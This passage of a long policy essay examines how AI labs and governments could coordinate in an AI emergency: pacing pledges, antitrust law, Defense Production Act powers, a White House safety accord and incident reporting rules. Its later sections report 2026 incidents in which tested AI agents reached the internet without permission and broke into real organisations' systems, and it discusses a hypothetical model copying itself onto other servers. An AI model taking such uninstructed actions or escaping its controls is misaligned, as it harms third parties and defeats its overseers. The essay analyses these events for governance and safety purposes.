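| Slower development | Delays the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Legal thresholds should block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities |
| Restrictions on release | Pauses general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Government or licensed testers should be able to block a release or internal training |
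| International agreement | Nothing it can do alone | Washington should negotiate with Beijing and keep its export controls |

The promises in the first column apply whatever Anthropic's rivals do, but Anthropic can still excuse itself from them because it can end an experiment whenever it likes.

Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model starts work on the next, but adopted a wait of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the wait might grow, and that even a short one would stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The mathematician Olle Häggström scathingly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six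 more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from some far more dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the true delay would be shorter because Anthropic's researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait.

The six-week delay looks more substantial. Amodei pointed out that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

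Evaluators matter most for building conditional pledges on these steps, because they could tell one company whether another was keeping its word. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that they would have much effect, pointing out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about enforcement, but an evaluator with no power to punish could still supply the reliable information two labs would need before either could safely promise to wait for 60 days if the other did.

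### What the other companies said and did

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

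Altman's reply is the closest example in this history to a conditional pledge that worked. One lab moved first on a specific measure, and its main rival promised the same day to match it. A White House accord later recommended similar access for evaluators across the industry. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than stopping work. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman did acknowledge that putting safety first would require a sacrifice, and he thought it worth making.

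Musk's three words did not commit him to any action that others could check. If someone endorses a slower pace without saying how much slower, or slower than what, a rival cannot tell whether he has kept his word. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned in its headline that carrying out the agreement would be harder.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said a few days after the essay that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That was more practical cooperation than Google's public endorsement alone would have suggested. Meta's position is less clear. Its employees signed the July letter, but it was not among the companies that consumers sued in September for agreeing to slow down.

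### Promises to relax if a rival goes ahead

Companies' safety policies also contain conditions under which they may do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

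In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind argued that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless everyone adopts them, and that it might therefore adopt them only if other organisations did too.

Anthropic's policy used to have a narrower clause, in a footnote, that let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Earlier versions also promised to hold a model back until the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do together. The new version promises to delay mainly when Anthropic is well ahead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, and Anthropic judges both conditions. Karpf's account suggests Anthropic was ahead by September, but a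 company whose rivals are a few months behind could easily decide that its lead is too small to count.

The argument for such clauses is that safeguards on one model protect few people if an equally capable model is available without them. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would use the other one. This is reasonable when the two models are interchangeable. But every company can reason this way and conclude that its own contribution to the danger is small. If one lab's careless release leads four others to weaken their safeguards, attackers have five models to try, and the safeguards would be harder to restore after the first lab changed course.

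The company invoking the clause would also have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and it would stand to gain from finding them inadequate. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so others would at least know what they could no longer rely on, as they do when a coalition member declares a caveat before an operation.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

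Suppose Anthropic finds a way of wording questions that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, and suspects it works on other models too. Anthropic can tell Google in confidence, and Google can test its own model that afternoon. Without an agreement, Anthropic's lawyers might spend days working out what the company could safely disclose.

The forum's public account of the agreement covers only the exchange of information. It mentions no duty to suspend a model, lend engineers or cut off a customer, so Google would be free not to act on a warning from Anthropic. The forum could therefore help members coordinate in an emergency, but joint action would need a further agreement. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the forum when it announced the agreement, so Alder could have used it to warn an American competitor but not Cedar.

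### When does a joint pause become collusion?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law since 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

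Labs that share the details of an attack, or develop a common test for dangerous capabilities, probably face fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement to cut off access to a stolen model is also easy to defend, because nobody has a legitimate interest in selling that access. The risk is much higher if five labs agree not to train larger models for six months. Customers would get worse products than they would have if the labs had competed, and a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output.

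Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court held that companies cannot defend limits on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to pause because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

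Companies can lawfully pause if each decides independently, even when all are responding to the same event. They can also lobby for a law together, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government, even from competitors who would benefit. The July letter is therefore legally safer than an agreement to slow down. A public conditional pledge is riskier, since "we will stop if you stop" looks a lot like an offer to make such an agreement.

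On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also claimed that paying subscribers could suffer, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

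The plaintiffs argue that the companies saw the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies saw the risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they treat as proof that the companies went ahead.

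The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a few enthusiastic posts amounted to an agreement, since nobody named a speed or a date. If the labs respond by making their public pledges more specific, they will find it easier to trust one another, but they will also give plaintiffs in the next lawsuit stronger evidence.

### Which exemptions exist?

The plaintiffs pointed out that, as of September, Congress had enacted no exemption for a slowdown. An amendment proposed in the House in June would have exempted some cooperation on AI (House Rules Committee, 2026). It defined "assistance" to include software, hardware, data and staff, so it might have covered the mutual aid labs would need in an emergency.

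The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a more promising route. It lets companies make voluntary agreements to prepare for a crisis, even if those agreements would normally breach antitrust law, as the Mercatus Center explains. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708, which covers these agreements, is permanent. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced in April that it had approved an updated agreement for the nuclear fuel industry.

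To use section 708 for AI, the government would first have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials would then draft an agreement with the labs and cloud providers on, for example, the theft of model weights. The attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) contains the official finding for the nuclear fuel agreement.

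A company that acted within the agreement could use it as a defence in an antitrust suit. Section 708 also provides a defence against some claims for breach of contract during an emergency, which would help a cloud provider that had closed an innocent customer's account. The company might still have to show in court that it had kept to the terms, because these are defences rather than immunity.

Section 708 suits an emergency plan better than a long slowdown. Officials could be fairly precise about a stolen model and the steps for containing it, whereas an agreement on how fast AI should progress would affect every customer for years. Either would need a willing government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration had criticized the companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair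 Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November, most of them opposed a new exemption too, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently expects to challenge a plan. Companies could get such a letter quickly, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

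Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued more mildly that existing routes give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for most of what labs would need to do in an emergency, but companies may still hold back if they are unsure what the law allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

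Even with an American exemption for a pause, a global lab would have to judge for itself whether the pause was lawful in Europe. Constantin noted that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

### Self-interest, unilateral restraint and China

The most common suspicion is that the leaders want to slow the race because they are winning it. Karpf accepted that Amodei might be sincere but argued that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June statement came days after Anthropic reportedly filed for the IPO, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

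O'Callahan (2026), one of the signatories, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that some critics looked for hidden motives because they found the alternative too disturbing. His testimony is worth something, but a company with sincere employees can still stand to gain. Anthropic's delay and its transfer of over 100 technical staff to safety work are better evidence, because the company gave something up. Investors did not seem to mind much, as the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the measures, though the rise may have had other causes.

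Critics also ask why companies want Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found some merit in this objection. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a simple test, in which the lab with the best model would let everyone else use it but agree not to use it for its own frontier research. Howard does not favour slowing AI down, but he argued that a lab that claimed to want this already had a way to do it.

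Anthropic's 14-day wait is a limited version of Howard's remedy. The full version would restrict the leading lab only until another lab overtook it, and the new leader would then have to accept the same restriction. Howard's rule therefore becomes a conditional pledge, and the first lab to follow it would be trusting the next leader to do the same. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company makes good practices fashionable and competitors copy them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this encourages competitors to copy the race as well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

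China is the hardest problem for every proposal that begins with American companies. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that tighter export controls on chips can preserve the lead. But he estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Legal waits of 60 to 90 days for each of Häggström's six generations would add up to between twelve and eighteen months. Labs would lose less time than that, because research would continue during each wait, but the delay could still use up much of the lead unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Export controls might slow the Chinese labs, but they also give Beijing a reason to refuse the international agreement that Amodei's third step requires.

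## Could one government take command instead?

Labs that are afraid to promise one another that they will stop could still all stop if a government ordered them to. An order would also apply to companies that would rather let others make the sacrifice, and it would ease the antitrust worries of companies willing to stop. Every major government can give some orders to companies on its territory, but legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other emergencies.

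### The case for a single commander

The obvious advantage of putting one government in command is speed. An official with authority over the hypothetical lab Alder and the cloud company Birch could have told Alder to describe its stolen model and Birch to look for it within hours.

A commander could also settle what a plan means. An official might decide badly about the hospital that may have been using Alder's stolen model, but the official, unlike Alder and Birch, would have no financial stake in the answer.

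The best argument for a single command is probably that it makes responsibility clear. A company that obeys a lawful order can point to the order when shareholders complain, and if the decision turns out to be wrong, the public knows whom to blame. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) wanted federal leadership with clear accountability for a similar reason, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The Allies who turned to Foch in 1918 also wanted one person to be responsible for one plan.

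But a commander's mistakes affect everyone at once. A British general could refuse Clark's order at Pristina, but a cloud provider given a lawful but foolish order to wipe its servers might have nobody to appeal to in time. Authority is also of limited use without expertise. The American government could give BP orders but could not replace BP's engineers.

### What could Washington order?

The president has no general power to take charge of AI companies in an emergency, so officials would have to adapt older statutes. The strongest candidate is the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements and also includes powers to compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined those powers after the Pentagon threatened to use them.

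The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. If officials needed thousands of chips to study a stolen model, a cloud provider would have to serve them first. Federal agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

A broader power lets the president make companies accept contracts. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium. A lawyer might argue that data centres are facilities, and that allocating their capacity includes denying it to a runaway model. But according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody can be sure how a court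 would rule.

The legal case is even weaker if officials want a product that does not yet exist, such as a program that hunts for copies of Alder's model. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies supply products they do not normally make. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. Courts have been wary of similar demands. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to use a different and weaker law to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York turned it down.

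When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the act's powers of compulsion had been extended only through September 2026, so the government can use them in a later emergency only if Congress renews them. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was still drawing on the act's funding in October to increase fuel production.

Two other laws look less promising. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties, and the Communications Act of 1934 gives him some control over communications networks in wartime. A Lawfare analysis concluded that courts would probably not let the government use either law to make American companies submit their models for vetting, and that even the Defense Production Act would be an unstable basis for doing so. Judges might more readily accept an order to stop an attack in progress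 than a permanent vetting scheme. However, a law about foreign threats is poorly suited to an American model that has escaped from an American lab.

In a short emergency, the government might get its way anyway. A company that defies an order under the Defense Production Act risks criminal penalties, so it would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, but an emergency that lasted only a weekend would be over by then. Threats may be enough without an order. In October Emil Michael, a senior defence official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

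### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred persuasion. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

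Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories agreed companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

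The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company will do | Deadline | Likely use in a joint emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Gives outsiders somebody to call, if the company shares the number |
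| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | May reveal beforehand whether the company would notice an escape |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Very little |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | May prevent some emergencies |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Very little |

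These terms do not cover a joint response to a crisis. The signatories have not promised to warn each other about an escaped model, lend each other engineers or cut off a stolen copy. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even if the accord covered emergencies, it would be a poor framework for shutting down rented machines, because Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing capacity, are not signatories.

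The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, predicted that they would form a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He urged that body to work with the government on notification procedures for major incidents. Such procedures would be useful, and the meetings already provide a place to negotiate them.

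Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for later legislation.

### Who would give the orders?

The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing Washington has to a commander for an AI emergency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its remit reportedly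 includes how Washington should respond to incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Until the task force answers that question, several officials share the work. Clayton and the national cyber director run a group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents, as Stan (2026) described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main link to Clayton's group, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. A lab with an escaped model could call any of several officials, but it might not know which of them could authorise action. The government could fix this by naming one person, without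 passing a law.

### What companies must report, and how soon

A commander can act only on what companies disclose. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the time limits set by the main European and Californian rules.

| Rules | Time limit for a report | What the authorities may then require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for some other harms | The European Commission can demand safeguards, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and can fine a company that refuses |
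| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 15 days for other critical incidents | The law includes no power to shut a model down, but the state can seek penalties from a company that fails to report |

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. The European code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

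These deadlines are too long for the first night of a crisis. Birch cut off its copies of Alder's model ten hours after Alder discovered the theft, so a company could meet a two-day deadline and still report after the emergency was over. The Commission's powers are also better suited to a compliance dispute than to a model spreading between servers, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model or talk to its developer before restricting it. California's 24-hour rule is the most useful, but it applies only once somebody recognises that lives are at risk.

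Federal reporting is voluntary. The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, keep tamper-resistant logs, and find the root cause of an incident before restarting a system.

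The definition excludes cases in which an outsider directs the model. If Alder's model had copied itself to Birch's servers on its own initiative, that would be a control incident, but if a thief had put it there, it would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Alder might not know at first which had happened, so a reporting system should accept reports that leave the category blank.

Companies may also hesitate to be candid. Hoefer points out that a report detailed enough to prevent the next accident could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Companies will probably worry more about this because the Justice Department, an enforcer, has a direct link to the task force, and because Michael, who has made threats, is designing the reporting system. The European code partly addresses the problem by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Washington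 could do the same, but a promise from regulators would not stop private lawsuits.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further in fitting AI into its existing emergency management system. Since the early 2000s it has had a single national framework that assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and allows governments to requisition private property, which might include data centres. The February 2025 national plan added AI security incidents to this framework.

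The plan lists AI among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", but does not specify who would order a lab to shut down a model. The country's cybersecurity standards committee released more detailed guidance for companies, first as a draft in December 2024 and then in final form in September 2025. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time. It also advises them to prepare for emergencies, act quickly during them and review their own performance afterwards.

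Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to make every leading developer commit in advance to specific precautions for when its models reach dangerous capabilities. This might prevent some emergencies, but they say they are less concerned with how to respond to one. A Chinese official facing an escaped model would still have broad powers and an established hierarchy, which an American official couldn't count on, but might have no tested procedure for using them on AI.

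Few other countries seem better prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries as of 31 August, before the White House accord. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only about 40 per cent had them for responding to incidents, coordinating during emergencies and learning from them. Seven had stable arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and six had them for reporting incidents and near-misses at home. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

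Even the figure of seven may overstate governments' preparedness. The assessors combined notification, case sharing and exercises in one indicator, so it does not show how many countries had ever rehearsed an AI emergency with a neighbour. They also relied on published arrangements, but a government may have better plans that it keeps secret, or may perform much worse than its published plans suggest. Chinese institutions wrote most of the assessment, with a British co-lead, and it excluded military uses of AI.

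### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government tested its power over an unwilling lab before it signed an accord with six labs. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using it for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

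Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic gave way by Friday, 27 February. Anthropic refused. That Friday, Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply-chain risk, according to the anonymous compilation *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). The government moved to exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it to serve.

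The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. It also argued that a company able to influence its model's behaviour was a security risk, because the armed forces might come to depend on a model that someone else could alter. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would respect two limits the company had held to since it began selling to the military. Anthropic's supporters could add that a contractor is normally free to decline work, and that the government knew what was in the contract when it signed.

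Rozenshtein thought the law on compulsion was unclear. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that this was a product it had never offered to anyone. He thought the government had a slightly stronger case on that question, but that an order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend and might breach the company's freedom of speech. He also noticed a contradiction in Hegseth's position, which treated Anthropic as both so dangerous that the Pentagon had to avoid it and so essential that the Pentagon had to commandeer it.

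The courts have split over two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

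Nearly nine months after the designation, the government had punished Anthropic but had not obtained what it originally wanted from it, which is a poor record for a government seeking command. Other labs reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the government had alternatives. But in an emergency involving Claude, another lab could not supply the people who understood the model.

The dispute is an imperfect guide to how a lab would act in an emergency. Anthropic was resisting permanent terms for weapons and surveillance, but it would probably be willing to help shut down an escaped copy of its own model. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company. A lab is more likely to resist if the government wants it to do something aggressive, such as use its best model to break into foreign servers and delete stolen weights. The lab might object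 that this could start a larger conflict, and a commander would then have to overrule the people who knew the model best or do without them.

### What a national commander cannot reach

If Alder's government had all the legal powers it wanted and one official to use them, Alder and Birch would act faster at home. The official could also order Birch's head office to cut off the machines in the allied country, but Birch might then have to break either its own country's law or the ally's. Cedar, the cloud company based in the rival state, would ignore the order. Similarly, European regulators can keep a model off the European market but cannot stop its developer from training it in California.

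Export controls and sanctions can extend a government's influence abroad, but they take months to work, and a rival state can retaliate. Command at home could still make negotiations with other governments easier, because one official could say what the country's companies would do and make sure they did it. The Coast Guard's position in the Gulf of Mexico may be a better model for this than a general's. An official could lead a unified command that included the labs and cloud providers, and compel one of them only if it refused to cooperate.

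The same preparations might alarm a rival. Chinese officials would see the American intelligence chief and a senior defence official take charge of the leading labs, government work get priority at data centres and foreign customers lose access. Those steps would make sense if a model had escaped, but also if Washington were preparing a cyberattack or a crash programme to build more powerful AI. Beijing might respond by putting its own labs under emergency control, which would look just as threatening to Washington. Engineers on both sides who might have shared information informally would then need permission to talk.

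Before taking control, a government could reduce the danger by using the planned American-Chinese channel to tell its rival what the measures would be and when they would end. The rival might not believe the message, but it could watch whether the controls expired on time. Officials could make that promise more easily if their emergency orders included an expiry date from the start.

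## What do recent AI incidents and exercises show about coordination?

In 2026 AI models from several companies broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests, and the companies had to decide whom to tell and how soon. No government took command, and no agreement set out what each company should do. The break-ins were small compared with the emergencies that worry governments, and the developer or tester could mostly end them by stopping its own tests. They are therefore evidence about how companies notify others, which is one of the easier things to agree on beforehand, but not about whether rivals would shut something down together.

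### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. Its first notice did not identify OpenAI as the source (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's security staff received their first alert only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

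OpenAI could have understood the danger sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI had unity of command, with a single chief executive and every legal right to stop its own models, but that did not get the warning to the people who needed it.

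### How the warning spread to other labs

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July the company had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside firm involved in the tests, and tried to notify the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and urged other labs to do similar reviews.

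Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's rivals. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed the following week. Anthropic's notice two days earlier probably prompted Irregular to look. An automated summary in OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) links a Meta model to Irregular's tests. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Google's case became public more than a month after Anthropic had urged its competitors to check.

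This is the year's most encouraging episode for unity of effort. Anthropic stopped its tests within two days of a rival's announcement, without being ordered to. The announcement was public, so every lab knew the others had heard it too. But Anthropic's account mentions no private warning from OpenAI, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The quickest known warning between companies went through a supplier that happened to work for both labs.

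Anthropic also had an obvious reason to suspect that it had the same problem. It could stop the tests with fairly little disruption, because pausing an evaluation didn't take a product away from customers.

Moving quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September it also withdrew its claim that the July cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in how the models themselves behaved. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its staff said that their wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

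Anthropic was right to publish early, because the victims needed the facts more than a theory of the model's behaviour. Its mistake was to publish a fairly reassuring theory alongside the facts. An early warning to a foreign government could go wrong in the same way, and an official who had passed on the reassurance might be slow to correct it.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the fastest response. It started an evaluation on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI reported that containment took roughly an hour from detection. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission.

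The institute catalogued 19 such actions. Two involved an OpenAI model and 17 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the detection, and the institute told the public the next day. AAP reported that Anthropic was still working with the institute to get more details.

Six days is a long time to wait for a warning that could have fitted into two sentences. But the institute had already stopped the tests, and may have wanted to establish which model had done what. This was not simple, because one of the OpenAI model's actions used something the other lab's agent had left behind. Neither lab could have understood the whole event from its own model's behaviour, and only the institute had the records of both models.

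OpenAI responded by promising to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to improve testing practices. A lab can usefully convene this kind of technical work. It would be less suitable in a dispute over whose model had caused the damage because, unlike the New York Fed in 1998, it would have a stake in the answer.

### The Australian portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which runs the website.

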